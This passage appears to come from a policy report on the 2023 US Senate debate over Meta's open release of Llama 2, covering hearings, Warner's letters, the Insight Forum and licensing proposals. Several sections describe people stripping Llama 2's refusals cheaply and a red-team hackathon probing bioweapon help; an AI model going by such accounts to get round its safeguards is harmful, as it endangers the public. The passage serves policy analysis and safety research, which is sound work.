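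Anthropic stood to gain commercially from rules that made open releases harder, and critics were still making that accusation three years later. In July 2026 Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That is consistent with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked for tests and secure storage of weights, although a test that a model must pass can stop a release.

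### Bengio on evaluation before release

Bengio described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source and said that only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. He argued that publishing such code makes it available to every bad actor, and that as systems improve, those people need less expertise and little computing power. He repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

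Bengio said the companies that signed the White House commitments probably disagreed about which systems were dangerous. He wanted the government to write a definition and make sure developers' future releases were "very carefully evaluated" against it. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they do for medicine, because a wealthy bad actor could use a university's code to train a much larger system.

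This approach deals with Amodei's problem directly, since the evaluation happens while the developer still holds the only copies. It would also have filled the largest gap in the White House commitments, which let each company decide whether to publish. The difficulty is the definition, which the government did not have in July 2023 and which Bengio accepted would have to keep changing. Hinton's comparison does not help much here, because everyone agrees that a nuclear bomb is dangerous, but people disagreed about whether Llama 2 was.

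### Russell on liability

Russell agreed with both and raised the question of liability. He asked the senators to imagine a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to keep more than a few ounces in one place. If a customer bought several pounds and built a bomb, he argued, the company would still bear some of the blame. He said developers of open models had to start thinking about whether they should be liable for releasing things "ripe for misuse".

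Russell did not apply this to Llama 2, and he said it was not completely clear where liability should lie. But the label in his example closely resembles Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids using Llama 2 to develop weapons. By his reasoning, that policy alone would not protect Meta from liability if someone used the model that way.

One clear advantage of liability over the other two approaches is that a court can award damages even after the weights have spread. But a claimant must first show which model caused the harm. Russell therefore wanted a way to trace a harmful output to a model, and the model to its source. Earlier in the hearing he had described an encrypted store of everything a model produces, which a social media platform could search to check whether a text came from AI. That could work for a model on a company's servers, but someone running Llama 2 at home to write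 propaganda would have no reason to send copies of the output to the store.

Mackenzie Arnold warned in a statement to a later Senate forum that if Congress made companies liable for losing control of their model weights but did not restrict deliberate publication, some might publish the weights to avoid liability. Under such a rule, Meta could have been held liable for the leak of LLaMA but not for the release of Llama 2, which made the weights available to far more people.

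Russell also wanted the government to remove unsafe systems from the market. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposed requiring every provider to build in a way to shut down a system, including all copies and any system derived from it. Meta could not have met this requirement for Llama 2, because the model runs without any connection to the company.

Russell wrote that the spread of open source AI made enforcement harder and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". His long-term solution was to build checks into hardware, so that computers would run only programs that came with proof of safety or, at first, a signature from an authorised producer. Only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips, which makes hardware easier to regulate than software. He admitted that the change would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

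### The reply from open developers

Developers of open models had made their case to Congress in the two months before the hearing. In May 2023 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, welcomed scrutiny and stressed its commitment to transparency in written comments to the same subcommittee. On 22 June Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, appeared before the House Science Committee. Delangue argued in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) that openness makes AI safer because researchers and users can study a system, audit it and reduce its risks. He also called open source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*.

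Vipul Ved Prakash answered the senators more bluntly. His company, Together, ran a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data so that others could build open models. HeySoCal quotes him as calling the June letter about LLaMA a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". He thought the safety worries were a "panicked response" backed by little evidence.

Meta took a similar position. In June, Clegg spoke of making "more AI models openly available in future", according to Axios' *Meta to AI skeptics* (2023). In July, he argued that keeping models "under lock and key" was misguided.

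Delangue's argument about audits is partly right for Llama 2. Outside researchers could examine its weights without Meta's permission, which they could not do with GPT-4. But Meta did not publish the training data, so they could not check what the model had learned from. The argument also leaves Amodei's objection unanswered, because an auditor who finds a flaw cannot correct copies already downloaded. Prakash had a stronger argument about evidence, at least for the models of the time. Amodei largely agreed with him on this, and the witnesses' more serious warnings concerned models that did not yet exist.

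In an interview for POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, Delangue also argued that open models were necessary to stop large technology companies from gaining still more of the market. Hawley raised a similar concern at the hearing, where he called control of AI by "just a handful of companies and governments" a huge problem. But he counted Meta among those companies, and releasing Llama 2 did not give anyone else a say in what Meta would publish next or on what terms.

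Bengio saw that restricting access could make the concentration worse. In his written testimony, he proposed requiring a substantial share of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or goals that served the public. Amodei's suggestion of separate obligations for large companies would have spared small developers the direct cost of new rules. It could still have hurt those who built on Meta's models by leaving them fewer new models to work with.

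### Warner's letter to President Biden

Warner worried about models already in wide use, while the witnesses worried most about future models more powerful than Llama 2.

Warner (2023) welcomed the commitments in his letter of 24 July but objected that they applied largely to the companies' most advanced products, a result of the scope clause. He wrote that less capable models also carried risks of "misuse, security compromise, and proliferation", and could produce the most frequent cases of misuse because more people used them. He added that companies had released a growing number of "highly-capable open source models", which would benefit from similar commitments before release. The companies did not seem inclined to extend the commitments to either group of models on their own, so he urged the administration to keep pressing them.

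Warner's argument is about how often harm occurs, whereas the White House had concentrated on how bad it could be. The two concerns are compatible. Writing fraudulent emails requires only a cheap model that produces convincing prose, while help with a biological weapon would probably require a much stronger one. Warner gave no figures on misuse in the letter, so his claim about frequency is plausible but unproven.

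Warner formally asked the companies to extend all the commitments to "less capable models". He mentioned open models only in the criticism before that request. The distinction makes no difference for Llama 2, which was both open and weaker than GPT-4. If the companies had agreed, Meta would have had to red-team and report on similar models of every size, but it could still have published the weights.

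Warner also asked Biden to improve contact between AI companies and the security agencies. Leading companies had confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity, such as foreign actors using their tools to refine malware. He pointed to a provision in a pending intelligence bill that would have required the president to draw up a strategy for this. Such reporting depends on a company seeing what its users do, so it would have worked far better for closed models than for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

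### The August letters

On 16 August Warner made his request to the companies. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023) names the seven signatories and six companies that had not signed: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner asked the six to respond with their plans. He asked the signatories to extend the commitments to their less capable models and to make further promises to consumers.

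Warner (2023) did not name Llama 2 or LLaMA in his letter to Zuckerberg. He wrote that "leading vendors such as Meta" did not appear inclined to extend the commitments to weaker products or to those "released as open source models". He sent the same sentence, with only the company's name changed, to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both kept their leading models closed. The sentence is best read as a position on open models in general rather than a criticism of Llama 2 in particular, though it fit Meta better than most of the other recipients.

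The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2023) listed Meta among the recipients of his April letters on AI security, which CyberScoop reported contained detailed questions with a deadline of 26 May. His August letter to Meta contained no questions or deadline.

### Warner's further promises and public weights

In both rounds of letters Warner asked for development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release that would prevent:

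- the generation of intimate images of people without their consent, to which the August letters explicitly added child sexual abuse material
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics
- real-time facial recognition, where existing legal protections do not govern it
- the spread of capabilities for malicious cyber activity or for making biological or chemical agents

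Llama 2 produces text, so the cyber, biological and chemical risks were the most relevant to it. How much a developer can do about them depends heavily on whether it has already published the weights:

| What Warner asked for | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Development practices | Select the training data, add safeguards and test the model | Improve the next version, but not copies already downloaded |
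| Licence terms | Prohibit the listed uses | End the licence of a user found breaking the terms |
| Monitoring | Watch how testers and early customers use the model | Watch only the copies the developer runs, and rely on reports about the rest |

Of the development practices, leaving dangerous material out of the training data probably gives the longest-lasting protection. A user can remove a model's refusals fairly cheaply, but has to find and supply any knowledge the model never acquired.

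Meta's acceptable use policy already banned weapons development and malware, which met part of Warner's request on licence terms. The request created a problem for stricter believers in open source, because a licence that rules out particular uses does not meet the standard definition of open source. Licence terms also do little to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

Monitoring is the hardest promise for an open developer to keep. Meta could monitor any version of Llama 2 that it ran itself and require companies offering the model as an online service to monitor their customers. It could also search public websites for modified versions built for abuse, like the one based on Stable Diffusion, and ask the sites to remove them. None of these measures would reveal what someone did with a private copy. Warner asked for practices that "prevent" the listed uses, but even a closed developer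 could hardly guarantee prevention.

### Replies and results

Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the August letter. Meta (2024) sent Warner a letter about elections and AI transparency, dated 11 June 2024, in response to a later request. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) released it in August 2024 with other companies' replies.

Meta responded to the broader argument in its March 2024 submission to NTIA, where it maintained that an open approach leads to "better, safer products" and recommended that the government continue its work through the voluntary commitments (Meta, 2024). Meta's October 2023 statement still tied the promise on unreleased weights to the White House's definition of frontier systems, which is some evidence that the company did not adopt the wider scope Warner had requested.

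Three of the six companies that had not signed the commitments later signed them: Scale AI, Stability AI and Apple. Warner's letters may have added to the pressure on them, but the White House was seeking more signatories anyway. The administration also changed the scope clause in September, though not in the way Warner had asked.

Blumenthal and Hawley moved from questions to legislation. In September they proposed a framework under which developers of advanced models would need a licence.

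## The September Senate forum and the claim about biological weapons

On 13 September 2023, more than 60 senators attended a closed meeting on AI with invited speakers including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. Harris reportedly said that about $800 of work had removed Llama 2's safeguards, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg reportedly replied that anyone could find such instructions on YouTube.

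Blumenthal had only alluded to Llama 2 in July, whereas Harris named the model and described a specific danger. But Harris was a guest, not an official, and the forum placed no new demand on Meta. Later evidence supports his claim about the safeguards but gives little support to the idea that Llama 2 made a biological attack easier.

### How the forum worked

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. The September meeting was the first of nine. Schumer hosted it with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

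The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later said that AI did not fit neatly under any single committee. They wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other. People tend to speak more freely without cameras, but the hosts gave up the public record that a hearing produces.

*READ OUT*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, gives the number of experts as 22, while the working group's official list has 31 names. The figures match if each organisation is counted once, because nine organisations had two people on the list, including Meta with Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg. Most of the best-known guests ran technology companies, but the hosts also invited union and civil rights leaders and one academic, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face also attended, so Meta was not the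 only developer of open models there.

Each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, after which Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, an Associated Press report. The other senators could listen but not ask questions. This differed in several ways from the subcommittee hearing in July:

| | Judiciary hearing, 25 July | Insight Forum, 13 September |
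|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | A Senate subcommittee | Four senators, led by Schumer |
| Who spoke | Three experts, none from Meta | About two dozen guests, including Zuckerberg |
| Who asked questions | Members of the subcommittee | The moderators |
| Public access | Open | Closed to the public and the press |
| Record | Official record and written testimony | Statements that participants chose to publish, and leaks |

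Neither event could change the law, but a committee can draft a bill, vote on it, send it to the full Senate and issue subpoenas. The forum had none of these powers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the guests that senators would "listen and learn" and then rely on the committees to lead.

Senators from both parties criticized the secrecy. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Josh Hawley said he would stay away from what he called "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent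 the public.

The format's one advantage for the debate about open weights was that it put Meta's chief executive in the same room as a critic of the company's model. Meta had sent nobody to the July hearing. However, the format also meant that Meta did not have to answer the criticism on the record, and that nobody outside could examine the evidence.

### The exchange about Llama 2

The Washington Post, WIRED and other outlets covered the forum, but Miller found that little was publicly known about it beyond official statements, remarks to the press and leaks. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that one attendee would speak to the Associated Press only anonymously because of the forum's rules. Participants' on-the-record statements therefore need to be distinguished from what others said about the participants.

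Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, has confirmed that he criticised Meta's model. Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin described the meeting in its podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), released five days after the forum. The published summary mentions what it felt like "to critique Meta's LLM [large language model] in front of Mark Zuckerberg", but it gives no price and does not mention biological weapons. In an interview on the sidelines of the forum, Harris warned more generally that AI could threaten human existence if nobody restrained it, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*.

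The details of the exchange come from press reports. The Washington Post reported the figure of about $800 and the claim that Llama 2 had then produced instructions for a biological weapon, but did not name the weapon. The following week, two senators who had been present and a third person familiar with the forum told reporters that Harris had described asking engineers to take Llama 2 for a "test drive", and that after some prompting the model had given them a detailed guide to making anthrax.

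According to the two senators, Zuckerberg tried to play this down with his remark about YouTube. Harris replied that no such guides came up on YouTube and that, even if they did, Llama 2's level of detail was unusual. Nobody pursued the matter, and the meeting moved on to the next speaker. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention. By that senator's count, 24 of the 26 panellists had said roughly that the country should protect innovation but with safeguards. Meta declined to comment on this account, and Harris did not respond to the reporters.

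The accounts agree enough that the exchange very probably took place, but they differ on whether Harris's team had altered the model. The Post reported that the team first removed the safeguards, while the later account mentions only prompting. Both may be right, since someone who has removed a model's safeguards still has to prompt it. The difference matters for policy because only removing safeguards is a problem specific to open weights.

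Two people familiar with Meta told the same reporters that such an answer from Llama 2 was unsurprising. One of them said any language model above a certain size would answer similarly unless its developer deliberately limited it, and that developers limited products like ChatGPT more than open source releases. This is hard to reconcile with Clegg's claim in July that Llama 2 was safer than other models on the internet. But neither these people nor the senators offered any evidence that the instructions would have worked.

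### Zuckerberg's published remarks

Meta published the opening statement that Zuckerberg had prepared for the forum. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. On safety, he pointed to Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and its guide for developers. On access, he said that Meta was "not zealots" about open source and did not release everything, but that openness often created more value. He gave four reasons for thinking it responsible at the time:

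- **American leadership.** Other countries were working on open models, and the next best one came from Abu Dhabi. He thought it better for American companies, which can work with their own government, to set the standard.
- **Safeguards.** Developers can choose the training data, test and tune a model, and work with cloud companies that add further filters.
- **Security.** More people can examine open software, find its flaws and share the fixes.
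- **Economic opportunity.** Open models give more people and businesses access to the technology.

Harris's claim challenged the argument about safeguards. Zuckerberg wrote that the cloud companies' filters would protect the systems "most people will actually use". Such filters address everyday misuse well, but someone planning an attack can avoid those systems by downloading the weights. Of the measures he listed, only the choice of training data offers much protection once a user has altered the model.

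The point about Abu Dhabi matters because restricting Meta alone would have prevented little harm if a would-be attacker could get a similar model from abroad. That argument depends on the foreign model being about as capable as Meta's, and Zuckerberg did not compare the two.

Zuckerberg prepared the statement before the meeting, so it does not include his reply to Harris. In it, he defended open release only for the technology of the time. He said Meta would "reconsider this approach" if AI came close to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He did not explain how Meta would recognise that point, and a model could help with a biological attack well before reaching it.

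He returned to this caveat in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, when the decision was still up to Meta, he said the company would resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

### Could people remove the safeguards cheaply?

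This part of Harris's claim is credible. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that people had stripped the safeguards from some open-weight models within days of release. The researchers themselves used a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed.

That does not confirm the $800 price, but the exact figure hardly matters, because anyone with the means to attempt a biological attack could afford many times as much. Meta had also published the base version of Llama 2, which never had the chat version's safeguards. A policy that relied on Llama 2 refusing dangerous requests would therefore have given little protection against a determined user.

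### Was the answer accurate?

A language model can produce detailed, confident instructions that are wrong, and a senator or a software engineer would probably not notice the mistakes. A biologist with the right experience would have had to check whether the answer was dangerous, and the accounts of the forum mention no such check. Harris had good reason not to publish the text, but a government laboratory could have assessed it in private.

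There is reason to doubt Harris's claim, given what was known about AI models in 2023. In July, Amodei had told senators that the most advanced systems might be able to help people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Llama 2 was well behind those systems, so it would be surprising if it could already do so reliably. Meta's researchers called their weapons-test findings "marginal" but published no figures, so outsiders cannot compare those findings with Harris's.

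Gopal and colleagues came closest to testing the claim on Llama 2 itself. They held a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus by typing openly malicious requests into two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, one tuned to remove its restrictions. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how strong their safeguards were.

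Comparing the two copies was a sensible way to study what safeguards do, though less useful for judging how dangerous the model was. A hackathon can show what people learn from a model, but not whether they could carry it out in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies. The conclusion is a forecast about future models based on an experiment with Llama 2, not a finding that someone could have used Llama 2 to start a pandemic.

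### Did Llama 2 add to what people could already find?

Zuckerberg's reported reply raised the right question, which is whether a model adds anything to what is already online, but did not answer it. Even if all the information is online, a person still has to find it, judge which sources are reliable and put the pieces together, and a model might do much of that work. Harris's answer about the level of detail does not settle the question either, because a detailed guide may still be wrong.

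A fair test compares how well people do with a model and the internet against how well others do with only the internet. The difference is one measure of marginal risk, which NTIA later made central to its study of open weights. Gopal and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, so their exercise could not measure marginal risk.

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study that compared planning a biological attack with help from AI to planning one with the internet alone. According to EA Crux Project's wiki article *Bioweapons*, 12 teams spent 80 hours each developing plans, some with AI and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

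Given the publication date, RAND must have used models from 2023 or earlier, so the study tested models of roughly Llama 2's generation. The result fits Zuckerberg's position better than Harris's. But with only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also assessed only plans, and a model that does not improve a plan might still help someone who gets stuck carrying it out.

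*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Although the trial did not test Llama 2, it is probably the best evidence on whether Llama 2 could have helped an amateur. The models it tested were about two years newer and much more capable, so if they gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, Llama 2 is unlikely to have given them one. However, a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest benefit, and the newer models may have refused some questions that an altered Llama 2 would have answered.

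The trial is weaker evidence about people who already have some training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Far fewer people could misuse tools that help only those with a doctorate in biochemistry and a well-equipped laboratory than tools that help an attacker with no expertise. The article also discusses specialised AI tools for designing biological materials, most of which are open source and have no guardrails. General AI agents may soon be able to run these tools for users who could not run them alone, a risk that a trial of novices using mid-2025 language models cannot measure.

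A null result for one generation of models also cannot settle the question for the next, because researchers need months to run and publish a trial, and developers release stronger models in the meantime. EA Crux Project notes that some major AI companies have already activated their strictest safety measures because of biological risks, despite RAND's result. Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Tests of a model's knowledge are quick to run on each new model, but they do not show whether a person could use that knowledge. By August 2026, the largest AI companies were themselves warning about biological weapons and asking for more guardrails, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026).

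This uncertainty matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights if a later study finds the model dangerous. The evidence so far suggests Meta's release of Llama 2 did little to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it cannot show that a much stronger model would be equally safe to publish.

### What the Senate did afterwards

Schumer asked everyone at the forum whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and reported that every person raised a hand. That would include Zuckerberg, but the question was too broad to show what anyone thought about open weights. Participants disagreed about particular measures. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that some other companies favoured.

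According to Miller, nobody at the forum proposed or promised new voluntary commitments, and several senators worried that the meeting would lead nowhere. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) described a stronger consensus that the government should act, but little chance that it would soon, because Congress was preoccupied with a budget dispute.

The working group's later policy roadmap briefly summarizes the first forum. The summary lists jobs, national security, elections and healthcare among the subjects discussed but does not mention Llama 2, Harris's claim or open models. The roadmap links to written statements from participants in the later forums, but not from participants in the first.

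In the roadmap, the working group encouraged Senate committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open source, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. The senators acknowledged that AI could increase the risk of biological weapons and referred the committees to the recommendations of two national commissions, one on biotechnology and one on AI. The group also encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, but the roadmap had no legal force, and Meta remained free to publish the weights of its next model.

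## Licensing proposals and Meta's testimony, September to December 2023

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a federal licence to develop advanced AI models. The requirement would probably have covered a model like Llama 2. Later that month Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The senators did not turn their proposal into a bill that year, and Congress enacted no restriction on publishing model weights.

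### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The two senators announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September as a blueprint for legislation, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023). The text, from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, is about a page long and mentions neither Meta nor open models. It would have required a company to register with a new, independent oversight body if it developed either of two kinds of model:

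- "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example
- models used in high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example

To hold a licence, the company would have had to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, control of training data, and reporting of harmful incidents. The body would have had the power to audit applicants. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to keep the industry from gaining control of it.

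The framework's liability section applied to AI companies whether or not they needed a licence. If a company's model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm, the oversight body could act against the company and the people harmed could sue. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that largely shields online services from liability for what their users post, did not protect AI companies.

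Someone harmed by an altered copy of Llama 2 might therefore have been able to sue Meta. But the senators did not explain how a court should divide the blame between the company that published a model and the person who removed its safeguards.

### What a licence would have required before a release

The framework has no rule about publishing weights. Its conditions would still have affected an open release, because a company that offers weights for download is deploying its model. In Meta's position, a company would have had to take several steps before the release:

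1. Register the model with the oversight body.
2. Assess the model's risks and decide how to manage them.
3. Test the model while it still held the only copies.
4. Show that it had proper control over the training data.
5. Prepare disclosures on the training data and on the model's limits, accuracy and safety.
6. Set up a system for reporting serious incidents after the release.

Meta had already done much of this for Llama 2, including the testing and most of the documentation. The largest change would have involved the training data, which Meta had not published. The framework called for developers to disclose "essential information" about that data and to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate a model. Incident reporting would have been the hardest requirement to meet well, because Meta cannot see what people do with private copies.

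The senators' proposal left it less clear whether the oversight body could have stopped a release. It required testing but did not say what result would justify refusing a licence, or whether the body had to approve each new model. If the licence covered the company rather than each model, a developer with four well-run programmes might have been free to release any model. The body could presumably have withdrawn the licence afterwards, but that would have affected only the company's next model, not the weights already in circulation.

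In the framework's section on national security, the senators asked Congress to use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of "advanced A.I. models" to China, Russia and other adversaries. Applied literally, this rule would have ended open releases of any model that counted as advanced, because a company cannot publish weights openly and also keep them from China. However, American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the senators did not say whether they wanted to end that exemption for AI.

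### Would Llama 2 have needed a licence?

Llama 2 was clearly a general-purpose model, so the answer depends on what "sophisticated" meant. The only example the senators gave was GPT-4, which was much more capable than Llama 2. A company could have argued that they meant only models of that class.

But in their June letter about LLaMA, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that the model differed from earlier public ones in its "size and sophistication". The largest Llama 2 model was slightly bigger than the largest LLaMA and scored higher, so the senators probably considered it sophisticated too, although an oversight body would have had to apply the wording of a statute rather than the letter.

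Llama 2 might also have fallen into the second category if someone used it in a high-risk situation, such as screening job applicants. The framework puts the duty on companies "developing" such models. That could mean Meta, which trained the original, or the company that adapted it for hiring. Meta would often not have known about the use, so putting the duty on the company that adapted the model seems more workable.

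CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that Congress would need to define key elements before it could license AI companies appropriately. Even a quickly enacted law would have come too late for the Llama 2 release, which took place seven weeks before the announcement.

### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee questioned Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. None of them named Llama 2, but they discussed the main difficulty of licensing open models, which is that anyone can copy them.

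Smith strongly supported the framework. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he compared an AI licence to a driving licence and said a company should not make a model available until it had passed "through that gate". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the licence would be for training, selling or using a model, Smith said mostly for deployment. He suggested a system like aviation's, in which a regulator certifies a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. He said a developer might also have to tell the authorities when it started and finished training.

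Smith's version was stricter than the text of the framework because each model would need its own certificate. Under it, Meta could not have published the weights of a covered model until the regulator was satisfied that the model was safe. Microsoft had commercial interests on both sides, as it was the main investor in OpenAI and Meta had called it the preferred partner for Llama 2, according to Reuters' *Alibaba's cloud unit brings Meta's AI model Llama to its clients* (2023).

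Earlier in the same exchange, Ossoff had asked about models less powerful than the leading ones but still dangerous. Smith agreed that the problem was hard. He imagined an academic who builds an open source model that does only four things well, one of which could help create a new virus. A licensing system aimed at the largest models would miss it, but if the system covered every model, only big companies might be able to comply. As a partial answer, Smith suggested building safety controls into data centres so that open models running there could not cause that kind of harm.

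Dally said a model could easily be taken out of a data centre because the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. He added that people could train models anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation. He said the best developers would go elsewhere if American rules were too strict. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models and would lose business if fewer people built them.

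Dally and Smith both favoured regulating deployment, but they apparently meant different things by it. For Smith, a developer deploys a model by making it available, so a regulator can act before the weights are public. Dally mostly discussed particular applications, such as a model that selects a medical procedure. Rules for applications would cover a hospital that adapts Llama 2, but they would do little about a fraudster who downloads it without seeking approval.

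Ossoff also asked how any government could control a small, dangerous model without international law and extensive surveillance of the internet. Hartzog replied that tracking every stage of AI development was impossible, and he worried about the surveillance an attempt would involve. He preferred to hold companies responsible for their designs, for example under product liability rules for defective products. Hartzog did not apply this to open weights, but a claimant could use the same reasoning to challenge a company's decision to publish a base model with no safeguards.

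Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and was more likely to take small steps.

### LeCun's case for open models

On 19 September, LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Warner chaired the hearing. LeCun, a founder of modern AI research, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but he and Bengio reached nearly opposite conclusions about powerful open models.

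*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) makes three main arguments for open models. The first is that they are safer because many researchers and developers can test them, find weaknesses and fix them. The second is that they spread opportunity by giving businesses and universities tools they could not afford to build. The third is that an open model can become an industry standard, as open source software did for the internet, so that dozens of companies do not each have to build their own. LeCun wanted that standard to be American so that the models underlying other products would reflect American values.

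But he added that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He said companies would keep some models private, and many would sell closed products built on an open base. He did not say how a company should decide which models to withhold, and he proposed no outside check on that decision.

Ding agreed that openness had helped to spread basic technology such as internet protocols, but he was less convinced that it was the best way to limit harm from "specific, powerful models". He preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, in which outsiders use the model through a programming interface and the company can set rules for them. He also mentioned a proposal by Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to let outside researchers study versions of a model saved during training so that they could look for dangerous abilities before a release.

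LeCun told Warner that the systems released so far were "basic infrastructure" and not particularly useful until someone adapted them. His description was fair for the base version of Llama 2, but Meta had released a chat version that people could use immediately. Meta's licence was also an awkward basis for a common standard, since it barred companies from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

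Ossoff asked LeCun whether he wanted Congress to require open models or merely thought them preferable. LeCun replied that the government should neither mandate openness nor regulate it "out of existence". He described a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which AI has reached human-level intelligence and everyone uses an AI assistant for almost everything they do online. He thought it would be too dangerous for a few companies to own such systems, because one company could not represent all the world's languages, cultures and opinions.

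LeCun went further than Zuckerberg, who had told senators six days earlier that Meta would reconsider its approach if AI came close to superintelligence. LeCun thought greater abilities made openness more necessary. The two positions are compatible only if there is a clear gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Questions about Llama 2 and misuse

In the most direct question about Meta's decision, Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the safety team at Meta, or at any AI developer, could understand a system's risks well enough to judge whether to make it open.

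LeCun answered that the original LLaMA was not open source, because Meta had vetted the people who could download it and barred commercial use. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a team separate from the developers had spent thousands of hours on red-teaming. Meta had then given the model to hackers at DEF CON, corrected the problems and offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses.

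The vetting had failed because LLaMA's weights leaked within days, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that LeCun did not mention the leak in his answer. He also presented DEF CON as a limited test that gave Meta some assurance about the model, although the event took place after the public release. No senator corrected him on either point. He also did not establish whether the people carrying out the process he described could foresee the results.

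Warner took up that gap near the end. He said Facebook might have passed similar tests when it was new, because nobody would have foreseen its effects on mental health or Russia's use of it to influence elections. He asked whether the public should trust AI companies to test their own products. But he saw one argument for open models. Users had quickly got past ChatGPT's safeguards, he said, and an open model would have more well-meaning hackers looking for such flaws.

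LeCun replied that regulation already existed for this purpose, citing driver-assistance systems and AI that analyses medical images. His approach would put the legal duty on whoever sells the finished product, while Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to regulate the developer of the underlying model. LeCun's approach would burden research and small companies less, but it would not cover people who use a model to cause harm without selling a product.

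He also argued that AI was the best defence against its own misuse, since its well-intentioned users would be far more numerous and better resourced. Meta, for example, already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda. The argument holds where a platform stands between the attacker and the public, but it is less reassuring for threats such as biological weapons, where even a well-equipped defender may be unable to undo the damage.

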